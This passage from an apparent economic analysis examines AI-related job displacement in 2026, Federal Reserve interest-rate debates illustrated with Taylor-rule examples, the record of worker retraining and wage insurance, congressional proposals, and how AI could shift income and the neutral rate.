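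Companies choose which reasons to give for layoffs. Some may be AI-washing, as Gownder suspected of Block, and others avoid mentioning AI. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January, more than all the cuts attributed to AI in January and February combined. It was investing heavily in AI at the time but didn't give AI as the reason. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, pointed out in April that companies can also cut jobs to free up money for AI. A company that lays off its marketing staff to pay for data centers could honestly give AI as the reason, even though it hasn't automated marketing.

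Announced cuts also don't measure net job losses. Amazon said it would keep hiring in areas that mattered to its future, and people who lose one job often find another. Layoff counts leave out vacancies that a company doesn't fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment happens mainly through hiring, so the effect they describe could keep growing while layoff announcements stayed low.

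Andy Challenger said of the November report that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI for job cuts and connecting it to long-term plans for how their work gets done (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). If that continues, displacement is spreading beyond the tech companies that had overhired. But employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts of all kinds from January through November than in the same months of 2025, and *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows hiring plans up 36 percent for the year.

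Goldman's economists think a larger wave of layoffs is still to come. They estimate that AI could eventually displace about one worker in eleven, and they found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they expected the low-hire, low-fire market to last another year. If they are right, Cook's warning can't be judged on a year of growth alone. The losses would come in the next recession, when weak spending would also cause layoffs, and it would be hard to separate the two causes.

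### Jobs that AI has created

The clearest job gains so far are in construction. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment tied to data centers has grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the overall construction trend. The estimate was 212,000 at the start of June, so it rose by about 18,000 a month in the second half of the year.

On the loss side, Goldman estimated in April that AI was reducing US employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month. According to Rework, a business blog, AI was eliminating about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and adding 9,000 by making them more productive. By June, the net loss was about 11,000. BeInCrypto's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month* pointed out that the April estimate left out data center construction. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that AI's job gains have recently matched or exceeded its losses,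 the opposite of what Cook feared.

The 319,000 figure may overstate job creation, because it measures how far data center construction has outgrown the rest of the industry rather than counting workers. An electrician who leaves an apartment project for a data center can raise it without any new job being created. Some of this has probably happened, since borrowing is expensive and home building is under pressure. Most of these jobs also come from spending on AI rather than from anything AI has made possible, so they may not outlast the building boom.

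The gains also go mostly to different people, so most of the hardship Cook described could occur even if construction gains offset office losses in the national total. But the total still matters because her warning was partly about unemployment across the economy.

There is less evidence of other new work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that applications to start businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. But they track established firms, many of them large, so their data would mostly miss jobs at new companies. The data also can't be used to identify new occupations, because every job title is fitted into a classification from 2010. Early research on startups built around AI suggests they have smaller and more senior staffs than other startups, so they may offer fewer jobs to beginners.

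### Low unemployment without hiring

The latest figures look contradictory. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the government lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. But the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, below January's 4.3 percent.

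The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November because the labor force shrank. About 178,000 people left the labor force that month and a million over the past year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). J News Network (2026), in *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million, which at a 4.0 percent rate implies a labor force of about 172 million. If the labor force grew by 100,000 a month, employers would have to add 96,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment at 4.0 percent. If they added none for a year, the rate would rise to about 4.7 percent. But if the labor force shrinks by 83,000 a month, the average for the past year, employment can fall by 80,000 a month without raising the rate.

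A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence against displacement than it would have been a few years ago. How much weaker depends on why people are leaving the labor force. Immigrants who go home and workers who retire on schedule have not lost jobs to AI, but a 30-year-old who gives up looking for work might have, and would be part of the falling participation that Cook mentioned in Washington. McCrory reported a high employment rate for people aged 25 to 54, which suggests that few people of that age had given up looking by June.

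Economists disagreed about how to read the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers are running out of people to hire. But hourly wages had risen only 3 percent in a year, less than the 3.7 percent inflation rate, and employers very short of staff would probably be paying more. The wage figures fit better with KPMG's view in August that the demand for workers and the supply of workers were falling together. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

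AI is not an obvious cause of November's losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Today's AI does little of the work of waiters or truck drivers. Manufacturing and construction, which are benefiting from the data center boom, together added 21,000 jobs. The overall loss is also much smaller than the survey's margin of error of over 100,000, so it is safer to say that employment was flat. Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, so a drag of the size Goldman estimated, 11,000 to 16,000 jobs a month, would be noticeable but not decisive.

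### Signs that losses are running ahead

If AI were displacing workers faster than new jobs could absorb them, job losses in exposed occupations would probably spread from beginners to experienced workers, because employers can shrink a workforce only so fast by not hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. A decline among people in their thirties and forties should appear there within months, but there was none through June.

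Displaced workers would also take longer to find jobs, which in the earlier calculation raised unemployment even without extra layoffs. There may already be a sign of this. In late October, Goldman's economists found that AI layoffs were hurting workers aged 35 and older the most and that job searches were taking about five weeks longer, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, since experienced workers may seldom lose their jobs to AI but still have a hard time when they do.

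For the economy as a whole, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better guide than the unemployment rate or monthly payrolls. It falls when people lose work, whether or not they keep looking, and it is much less affected by retirement or lower immigration. A sustained drop would mean that new jobs were not keeping up with losses, though it would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

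Output data would help to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. In an ordinary recession, companies sell less and so need fewer people. If employment fell while output kept growing, and fell most in occupations exposed to AI, AI would be a much more likely cause. McCrory put productivity growth at 2.0 percent a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6 percent before the pandemic. With output growing a little above 2 percent, as Cook estimated for 2025, employment could hold steady at that rate. If productivity grew 4 percent a year and output growth stayed the same, employers would need almost 2 percent fewer hours of work each year, equivalent to about three million full-time jobs.

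## What interest rates and training can do for displaced workers

Cook said in Washington that the Fed may be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. AI lets each worker produce more, so total output can keep growing while some people lose their jobs. The Fed cuts interest rates in an ordinary downturn to revive spending, but in the case Cook describes, spending is already strong, so the extra unemployment "may not indicate increased slack." Lower rates would then mostly add to the demand for workers who are already hard to find. For example, hospitals would compete for the same nurses, and wages and prices would rise, while displaced translators would still be looking for work.

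Slack can increase even when growth is strong, because it depends on the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce, and AI raises both. If output grows by 3 percent in a year while capacity grows by 4 percent, growth is strong, but spending has fallen behind capacity and slack has increased. Basu and colleagues suspected that something like this follows a typical improvement in technology. If AI has this effect, a rate cut would help. Cook left room for this possibility by saying only that the unemployment "may" not be slack.

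Whether lower interest rates would help displaced workers depends on whether those workers could do the jobs that extra spending would create. Vacancies and wages offer some clues. If unemployment rises while hospitals still advertise thousands of nursing jobs and pay keeps climbing, the likelier explanation is a mismatch between workers' skills and the open jobs. Weak overall demand for workers is likelier if vacancies and wage growth fall together.

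Axios wrote in February that Fed officials would have to decide whether the job losses were structural or part of a normal movement of workers toward new jobs, which rate cuts can speed up. The economics blog Money and Banking argues that the usual labor market figures may not show which kind of AI transition is under way until long after the Fed has to act.

### A worked example

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate a central bank should set. The Fed consults rules of this kind but does not follow them mechanically. One version uses unemployment:

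i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + (u* − u)

Here i is the Fed's interest rate, r* is the neutral rate after subtracting inflation, π is inflation, u is the unemployment rate, and u* is the natural rate of unemployment. The recommended rate rises by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation and falls by one point for each point of unemployment above the natural rate.

Suppose the neutral rate is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent and unemployment has risen to 5.5 percent. In March, Reuters put the usual estimate of the natural rate of unemployment at around 4.2 percent. If that is still right, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 1.3, or 3.2 percent. If AI has raised the natural rate to 5.5 percent, the last term is zero and the rule gives 4.5 percent. Some versions of the rule give unemployment twice as much weight, which widens the gap between the two results from 1.3 points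 to 2.6.

The Fed can't observe the natural rate of unemployment (u*), so it could easily aim for the wrong rate. If it aims for 3.2 percent unemployment when the natural rate is 5.5, it encourages more spending than employers can meet, and inflation rises. If it aims for 5.5 percent when the natural rate is 4.2, it needlessly leaves 1.3 percent of the labor force, about 2.2 million people, out of work.

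### Whether AI raises or lowers inflation

Cook's argument is about u*, but other economists think AI will change the other terms of the formula or move u* in the opposite direction.

Krishna Guha of Evercore ISI expects the natural rate of unemployment to fall. He thinks workers who fear AI will stay in their jobs and accept smaller raises, so unemployment can go lower before wages push up prices. The November figures fit this fairly well, since wages lagged behind prices even though unemployment was low. But weak demand for workers could produce the same pattern without any loss of bargaining power, and inflation was still high. Guha and Cook could both be right, since mismatch between workers and jobs would push the natural rate up while smaller wage demands pushed it down. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

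Before he became Fed chair, Warsh argued that AI would hold inflation down. According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, the theory is that if businesses can produce more with the same resources, the economy can grow faster without inflation, giving the Fed more room to lower rates. Warsh compared this to Alan Greenspan's patience in the 1990s.

Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute said in the March Reuters article that people who expect AI to lower inflation soon "have got it exactly wrong." He reasons that AI has so far raised incomes much more than it has lowered prices. Rising share prices have made some households richer, and data center construction has strained electricity supplies and raised building costs.

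Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, gave the most detailed reply in a May speech in Iceland, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026). He compared AI to a "news shock," in which companies and investors expect large profits later and spend more now, so demand rises before the extra output arrives. He would resist the resulting inflation first and cut rates later if the productivity gains come. If the Fed cut rates now and the gains never came, it would be left with high inflation and less public trust.

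Musalem also said that a bigger AI boom may call for higher interest rates, not lower ones. If productivity jumps once and then returns to its old growth rate, firms' costs fall and inflation tends to fall too. But if people expect productivity to keep growing fast for years, households borrow against their future incomes and firms rush to invest. That extra demand can outweigh the cost savings and raise the neutral rate.

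He doubted that the Greenspan comparison helps Warsh. In the mid-1990s the Fed held off on raising rates, but it did not cut them to make room for higher productivity. It kept its rate above 5 percent while underlying inflation fell from about 3 percent toward 2. The inflation-adjusted rate was therefore above 3 percent, compared with about half a percent in September 2026. Greenspan also had help from shrinking budget deficits, expanding global trade and cheap commodities, and Musalem noted that such forces are now absent or reversed.

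Warsh's supporters could answer that low rates would encourage enough investment in AI to make up for any harm they did. Musalem replied that this takes faith both that AI will work as well as hoped and that the Fed's rate much affects how much companies invest in it. If lenders concluded that the Fed had stopped caring about inflation, they would also demand higher long-term rates, which would discourage investment.

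The table applies the formula to each view, with unemployment at 5.5 percent throughout. The numbers are only illustrations, and none of these people proposed them.

| View | Inflation | Neutral rate | Natural rate of unemployment | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The added unemployment is slack | 3% | 1% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| It is structural, as Cook thinks possible | 3% | 1% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
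| Workers lose bargaining power (Guha) | 3% | 1% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| AI holds inflation down (Warsh) | 2% | 1% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Demand from AI comes first (Posen, Musalem) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% | about 4.5% |

The same unemployment rate could justify cutting the Fed's rate to below 2 percent or raising it to 4.5 percent. Cook's and Musalem's explanations lead to almost the same rate for quite different reasons. Even if every displaced worker counted as slack, demand from the AI boom could leave the Fed little room to help them by lowering rates.

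The evidence from 2026 favors Posen and Musalem about the near term. Productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the past three years, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s, but Axios pointed out that the acceleration began before most companies had adopted AI. Musalem's staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter. Such estimates are slow to detect a new trend, so this is weak evidence against an acceleration that has just begun. *The AI Moment?*, from the San Francisco Fed, notes that most studies of the whole economy have found little effect of AI on productivity so far.

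The effect on prices is easier to see. In May, Cook pointed to higher prices for chips, high-tech equipment, software, electricity and water, and said that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion in data center investment.

Many economists expected both effects to be small. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* cites a University of Chicago poll of 45 economists, taken while Warsh was still the nominee. Almost 60 percent thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points each over two years. Under the formula, declines that small would lower the recommended interest rate by less than half a percentage point.

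### The September 2026 rate increase

On September 16 the Fed voted unanimously to raise its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. The increase was the first since 2023 and reversed a cut from the previous December (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). Warsh had once argued that AI made room for lower rates, but his first change as chair was to raise them, despite President Trump's threat to cut off much of the country's trade if rates did not come down.

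The main reason was inflation, which had been above the 2 percent target for more than five years. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, estimated that prices had risen about 3.6 percent in the year to August, or 3.2 percent without food and energy. The overall figure turned out to be 3.4 percent. The war with Iran had sharply raised energy prices. Warsh said the summer's figures did not convince him that underlying inflation had meaningfully improved.

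He was much less worried about jobs. Unemployment was around 4.1 percent, and both job openings and weekly hours were rising. His opening statement described productivity growth as strong and business investment as robust, but did not mention AI. Faster productivity growth had evidently not been enough to bring inflation down. This counts partly against the view Warsh held in 2025, though inflation might have been even higher without the faster productivity growth.

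Of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts, 12 expected one more interest rate increase in 2026 and four expected two more. The median forecast was for the rate to then stay unchanged throughout 2027.

With underlying inflation at 3.2 percent, unemployment at 4.1 percent, a natural rate of unemployment of 4.2 percent and a neutral interest rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 4.9 percent, about a point above the rate the Fed chose. If unemployment then rose to 5.5 percent and all the increase was slack, the formula would give 3.5 percent, less than half a point below the September level. With the same unemployment but inflation at 2 percent, it would give 1.7 percent. High inflation would therefore limit the Fed's response to AI job losses even if Cook is wrong about slack.

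Two weeks after the increase, Cook suggested that the Fed might have to be stricter about price shocks in general. It used to ignore a jump in oil prices, she said, because higher interest rates can't produce more oil but can put people out of work. She now thought the best response might be different, depending on the sectors affected (Saphir). If the Fed took this view, it would raise rates more often, sometimes when hiring was already weak.

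### How far a strong economy helps

Lower rates can help displaced workers even if they don't bring back the old jobs. A displaced translator, for example, could work for an employer willing to hire someone from another field, and employers do that more readily when they are short of staff. In the earlier illustration, a quarter or so of unemployed people found work each month, which means an average search of just under four months. When only a fifth did, the average was five months. Men laid off in a strong labor market also lost about half as much in later earnings as men laid off in a weak one.

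The Fed has good reason not to dismiss all AI unemployment as structural. Structural unemployment is hard to distinguish from other kinds, and some of the people AI displaces could do other work immediately if more of it were available. A strong economy also makes training more valuable, because trainees are more likely to find work afterward.

But lower interest rates increase demand across the whole economy. To create enough demand for one displaced translator to find a job, the Fed must also increase demand for nurses, electricians and apartments. That does little harm when inflation is at 2 percent. At 3 percent or more, it means higher prices for the displaced workers too, many of whom are living on savings or fixed benefits, and it may mean larger rate increases later. The case for using low interest rates to help displaced workers was therefore much stronger in 2019, when inflation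 was low, than in late 2026.

### What job training has achieved

Cook said that education, workforce and other policies may be better suited than interest rates to helping displaced workers because they are more targeted. Barr thinks the record of such efforts is discouraging, and most of the evidence on large American programs supports him.

Between 1963 and 1972, a US federal program trained 1.9 million people, partly to help workers cope with automation, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025). Men typically learned to be machinists, mechanics or welders, and women learned clerical work.

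Training programs are hard to evaluate because the people who sign up may be more determined than those who don't and might have found jobs anyway. In 2023, about 70 percent of people who left the main federal programs had jobs six months and a year later, but nobody knows how many would have had jobs without the training. The best studies avoid this problem by offering a program to some applicants at random and comparing them with the rest.

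The government has run two large national trials of this kind. The first, from 1987 to 1992, tested programs under the Job Training Partnership Act. Jacobs reports that participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and that any gains were mostly short-lived. The original evaluators, however, reported modest earnings gains for adults, though none for young people.

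The second trial tested the successor programs under the Workforce Investment Act. Intensive one-on-one counseling raised employment and earnings. Adding access to training did not raise them further within 30 months. This result is not conclusive, partly because 30 months is a short time to judge a course that may take a year or more. Still, the cheaper service did better, which matters to a government that has to help many people quickly.

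Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer match for Cook's scenario because it served people who had lost steady jobs to an economic change, foreign competition. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits. A national study compared participants with similar displaced workers outside the program. Participants were much less likely to be working in the first two years, probably because many were in class. Four years after losing their jobs, they were still working less than the comparison group and earning slightly less.

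The economist Benjamin Hyman reached a far more favorable conclusion. He compared applicants whose approval depended partly on luck, because some government investigators approved applications more readily than others. Over ten years, approved applicants earned about $50,000 more in total than those who were denied, though the yearly advantage had faded by the end. His comparison is probably the fairer one, because matching can't account for everything that leads people to seek help, such as expecting a long and difficult job search. Even by his estimate, though, displaced workers wait years for the benefit.

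Sector-based programs have the best record. They train people for particular jobs in a growing local industry, often with employers helping to design the course, and they screen applicants for basic skills and motivation. Lawrence Katz and other economists reviewed several randomized trials and found that these programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent. The gains came from better-paid jobs, not just from more participants having work. WorkAdvance, which operated in several cities, cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per person. Year Up, which combines six months of classes with a six-month internship, cost about $28,000.

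People displaced by AI may not get the same results. The trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers, many of them young, and a 50-year-old translator has more to lose by starting again. The programs also turn away many applicants, so a version that accepted everyone would probably do worse. Jacobs adds that the programs may change who gets good jobs without creating more of them. If a hospital has ten openings and a program prepares ten people to fill them, the trial will show a large gain even though ten other applicants have lost out. Some of the most successful programs also train people for IT support and back-office financial work, much of which AI can now do.

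Training works best when employers already know what they want. If jobs disappear before new ones appear, as Cook warns may happen, the occupations that will eventually absorb displaced workers may not exist yet, a further difficulty that she did not discuss. Jacobs found that the organizers of training programs often struggle to predict demand and that workers very often seem to move from one job that machines can do to another. The safest courses during a gap would be for existing jobs with persistent shortages, such as nursing, but those courses take years, and not every translator would want or be able to become a nurse.

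### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference for a limited time, so it doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will grow. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a small version for workers aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half the drop in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and the remaining $4,000 in the second.

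Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above the age limit with those just below it. Workers eligible for the insurance returned to work sooner, which was the main reason they earned more in total over the following years. The economists concluded that the program paid for itself even under cautious assumptions, because people who go back to work pay taxes and stop drawing benefits.

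This is encouraging for Cook's scenario, because long job searches are one of the main ways a gap between job losses and job gains would raise unemployment. But the payments encourage people to take jobs that exist, and would do much less if there were few. The insurance also doesn't help graduates who have never had a job, and it covers only two years of an earnings loss that can last twenty. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed.

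### Proposals in Congress

Senator Schatz's plans from February combine training with a trigger based on the unemployment rate. According to Axios' *Schatz plans AI jobs bills* (2026), the first bill would tax AI companies' revenue, with higher rates for companies with more revenue. The money would pay for retraining and for participants' living expenses and health benefits. The bill would also subsidize state and local governments to hire displaced workers, and require the federal government to retrain people for jobs in its own agencies.

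The stipend addresses one of the clearest weaknesses of earlier programs, that people with no savings can't afford to stop earning while they study. The public jobs address another, because they would exist even if private employers were not yet hiring.

The second bill would take effect if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. Grant and loan programs, regulators and policymakers would then have to give priority to how their decisions affect employment. That is quicker than waiting for Congress to agree on a response during a crisis. But regular unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks, so the first people to lose their jobs could run out of benefits just as the government began to respond. The shrinking labor force also makes the trigger less sensitive than it would have been a few years ago.

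Schatz does not appear to have introduced either bill. He and two colleagues had just tried to force a vote on a different bill when Grube interviewed him for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026). That bill would set up an AI safety board and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them.

Other Democrats have gone further with similar ideas. In the House, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs announced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax some uses of AI and help create jobs for people the transition leaves behind (Office of Representative Casar). Fortune (2026) reports that the act's two tax rates would start at 2 and 3 percent when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise with unemployment. This would raise more money when more people need help. But unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, when a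 higher tax would add to companies' costs at a bad time. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to create a trust fund for workers and jobseekers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

In October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed improving unemployment insurance instead. His bill would set national minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers, and let people collect for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Since the mid-1980s, unemployment has reached that level only after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. In the earlier illustration, in which job losses rose and hiring slowed, unemployment settled at 7.0 percent, below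 the bill's threshold.

Because benefits also add to spending, they don't eliminate the trade-off between unemployment and inflation that worried Cook, but they do make it much milder. If 2.2 million extra unemployed people each received $25,000 over a year, the total would be about $55 billion, less than 0.2 percent of GDP. All of it would go to people who had lost their jobs, whereas a rate cut large enough to help them would also encourage everyone else to borrow.

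Another advantage of Wyden's approach is that nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for general help of this kind. It notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists, and that demand for radiologists has since grown. A subsidy designed for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors more targeted policies, arguing that AI will affect some workers much more than others. That is probably true, but at the end of 2026 the clearest signs of harm were among young people who had never been hired, most of whom would not qualify for unemployment insurance, wage insurance or aid for displaced workers.

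## How the transition could change the distribution of income

Cook discussed inequality in both of her February speeches but made a different point in each. In Miami, she described the economy at the time. She said strong growth probably hid a difficult situation for many low- and moderate-income families. Far more of them were falling behind on their debts, and their spending had stagnated while richer households spent freely. This is sometimes called a "K-shaped" economy, after the letter's rising and falling arms. She also noted that unemployment among young people and Black Americans had risen since the spring of 2025.

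She did not attribute any of this to AI. Unemployment in both groups tends to rise and fall more than the national rate as the economy slows and recovers, so the weak hiring of 2025 could explain the increase. Most of the other pressures she named, such as inflation and decades of rising housing and childcare costs, began before AI was widely available to companies.

In Washington, Cook said the AI transition might raise income inequality, with "well-off consumers" receiving a larger share of income, and that this could lower the neutral rate. According to Curran, some of her colleagues had recently suggested that an AI productivity boom would instead raise the neutral rate.

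### From inequality to interest rates

Cook gave this argument only part of a sentence, but it has several steps. Richer households save more of each extra dollar than other households do. Suppose AI moves $5 of every $100 of national income to the rich, who save 30 percent of added income, from everyone else, who saves 5 percent. The rich spend $3.50 of the $5 and save $1.50. The others spend $4.75 less and save 25 cents less. Desired saving therefore rises by $1.25, and spending falls by the same amount:

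5% × (30% − 5%) = 1.25% of national income.

Companies now sell less and will cut jobs unless other spending makes up for the lost sales. That requires a lower interest rate than before, so the neutral rate has fallen.

The main research on this link comes from *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, a 2021 paper by Mian, Straub and Sufi for the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole. They used household surveys from 1950 to 2019 to compare two explanations for the fall in the neutral rate (r\*) since about 1980. A popular explanation was that the large baby boom generation had reached the age at which people save most, and the other was rising inequality.

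High earners are often middle-aged, so comparing rich and poor would mix the effects of income and age. Mian and colleagues compared people born in the same decade. The top 10 percent of each group saved 21 percent of their income on average, the next 40 percent saved 8 percent, and the bottom half saved 1 percent. Among people of working age, saving varied much less by age than by income.

The share of income going to the top 10 percent was almost 12 percentage points higher in 1995–2019 than in the two decades before 1983. If every group had kept its old saving rate, that shift would have raised total private saving by about 2.4 percent of national income. At the same ratio, a shift of 5 percent of income would raise saving by about 1 percent of income, so the example's 1.25 percent is a little high but not unreasonable. The example's saving rates of 30 and 5 percent are close to those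 other researchers found in Norway, though only people at the very top there saved more than 30 percent.

The neutral rate also fell steadily while the top income share rose. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two things that move in one direction for forty years will appear related. The paper's evidence on differences in saving rates is more persuasive.

### Objections to the saving argument

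The economist Fatih Guvenen (2021) pointed out in *What Explains the Decline in r∗?*, a commentary on the paper, that total saving in the United States fell by 3.8 percent of national income between the 1970s and 1995–2019. The rich saved more, but the bottom half went from saving 2.6 percent of their income to spending 6.8 percent more than they earned. The fall in total saving makes it hard to blame low interest rates on too much saving.

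Mian and colleagues answered that unless investment rises or money flows abroad, somebody has to borrow what the rich save. Lower rates push up the prices of houses and other assets, which lets everyone else borrow more against them. On this account, the extra saving caused the extra borrowing, and total saving could fall even while saving by the rich was pushing rates down.

Guvenen thought the mechanism was plausible but incomplete. People who lose income borrow to keep up their spending if they expect to recover it, which pushes interest rates up, but they cut back if they expect the loss to last. The effect of AI on the neutral rate could therefore depend on whether displaced workers expect their income to recover. It also depends on whether anyone will lend to them, and the rise in missed payments that Cook described in Miami suggests that some families were already close to their limit.

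He also pointed out that rich households keep little of their wealth in safe assets such as government bonds and invest some of it abroad, which weakens the effect of their saving on American interest rates. Those rates, he added, depend on worldwide saving and investment. Saving rose worldwide from 21 percent of income in the 1980s to about 27 percent in 2019, but inequality between countries was falling and the world's population was aging. The Overshoot's *Inequality, Interest Rates, Aging, and the Role of Central Banks* treats aging and inequality as complementary explanations, which is probably right.

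Inequality can also coincide with strong spending, as it did in the K-shaped economy of 2025. Cook allowed for this with the qualification "all else equal." The direction of the effect she described is plausible, but no good estimate exists of its size for AI.

### A higher neutral rate now, a lower one later

Cook's remark about inequality is consistent with her view that spending on data centers may have raised the neutral rate for now. Investment uses up saving, so if the AI boom added 1.25 percent of national income to investment, it would offset the extra saving in the example and leave the neutral rate unchanged.

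The timing of the investment boom and the rise in inequality matters more. The investment is already happening, and any large rise in inequality would come later, as displacement spread. If the boom ended just as income was shifting toward the rich, investment would fall while desired saving rose, and the neutral rate could drop quickly.

A low neutral rate leaves the Fed less room to cut in a recession, because it can't take its rate far below zero. Guvenen noted that low rates also raise the prices of stocks and houses, which rich households own disproportionately, and reduce what retirees earn on safe savings. Inequality could therefore lower interest rates, which could in turn widen the gap in wealth.

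### Who could gain and who could lose

Suppose a translation agency employs ten people at $60,000 each, then buys software that does the work of three of them and lays those three off. Together, the three lose $180,000 a year in wages until they find other work. Who receives that money depends on how much competition the agency and the software company face.

| Change in annual income | Cheap software, many rival agencies | Cheap software, few rival agencies | Only one company sells the software |
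|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced translators | −$180,000 | −$180,000 | −$180,000 |
| Customers, through lower prices | +$150,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency's owners | 0 | +$150,000 | +$10,000 |
| Software company | +$30,000 | +$30,000 | +$170,000 |

In the first two cases the software costs $30,000 a year. In the third, its maker has no competitors and charges $170,000, just low enough for the agency to want it.

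Every column adds up to zero. The agency translates as much as before, so at first the software only moves income from the three translators to other people. The country becomes richer when the three start producing something else. If job losses come well before new jobs, as Cook warned they may, the income that displaced workers lose goes to other people for longer before the country gains.

The seven remaining translators may get raises if checking the software's work makes them more valuable, but their pay could also fall, because three unemployed colleagues would probably do the same work for less. Barr said bargaining power is one of the things that will decide how widely people share AI's benefits.

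Consumers gain only if prices fall, and so far AI has mostly pushed them up. Irwin reported that in September Cook expected some of the increase in chip, computer and software prices to ease as supply caught up. She was more concerned that data centers were competing with the rest of the economy for construction workers and energy.

Even when AI lowers prices, it may do so unevenly. In Miami, Cook listed housing, education, health care and childcare among the costs that had risen faster than wages. Andreessen expects AI to change several of these industries slowly. A family that spends most of its income on rent and childcare would gain little from cheap software.

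Owners of capital are the most likely to gain, and they are a fairly small group. In November, Barr cited a Fed survey showing that the richest 10 percent of households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2 percent. Different Fed data he cited in July put the top tenth's share at 59 percent. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the bottom half owns very little by either measure.

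AI could also narrow income gaps among workers while widening the gap between workers and owners. Barr (2026) observed in his July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, that better-paid and better-educated people are much more exposed to AI than others. If AI mostly replaces people, the least exposed workers are the safest. Programmers' pay could fall toward electricians' pay, which would reduce wage inequality even as more of the country's income went to shareholders.

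### Barr on cheap AI and concentrated AI

Barr returned to the subject at Yale University on November 12. *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (Barr, 2026) followed up on the scenarios he had explored earlier in the year. Reuters (2026) reported that he suggested the country prepare for social strain from AI but did not predict it.

He contrasted two ways the industry could develop. In one, AI companies keep competing, and AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared," much as the internet did. A small business could then use it for skills it can't afford to hire. In the other, a few companies win, and a growing share of income goes to the people who own or invested in them. Smaller businesses would struggle to get comparable technology.

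There are reasons to worry about the second outcome. In July, Barr cited research by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on why AI may favor large companies. Better models require huge amounts of data and computing power, and big companies can spread the cost over more customers. AI also helps its makers develop the next model, so a company that gets ahead may find it easier to stay ahead. Barr said the resulting advantage could be unprecedented.

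But competition has kept access fairly broad so far, he said at Yale, according to *US* (2026), an account of the speech by the Indian news agency IANS. Some businesses may also be able to meet most of their needs with smaller models. For example, a translation agency won't pay $170,000 for the best program if it can switch to a slightly worse one for a tenth of the price.

Cheap AI could still displace workers. In the example, the agency would keep all ten translators if the software cost more than $180,000, but would have a strong financial reason to replace three of them if it cost $30,000. Competition among AI companies spreads the gains more widely, but it also makes more tasks worth automating. Barr acknowledged in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality.

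He was more reassuring about the labor market. He said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and that AI was raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations. He expected companies to automate tasks with clear boundaries and predictable results sooner than work that depends on judgment or relationships. But like Cook, he was worried about the transition.

### The record low labor share

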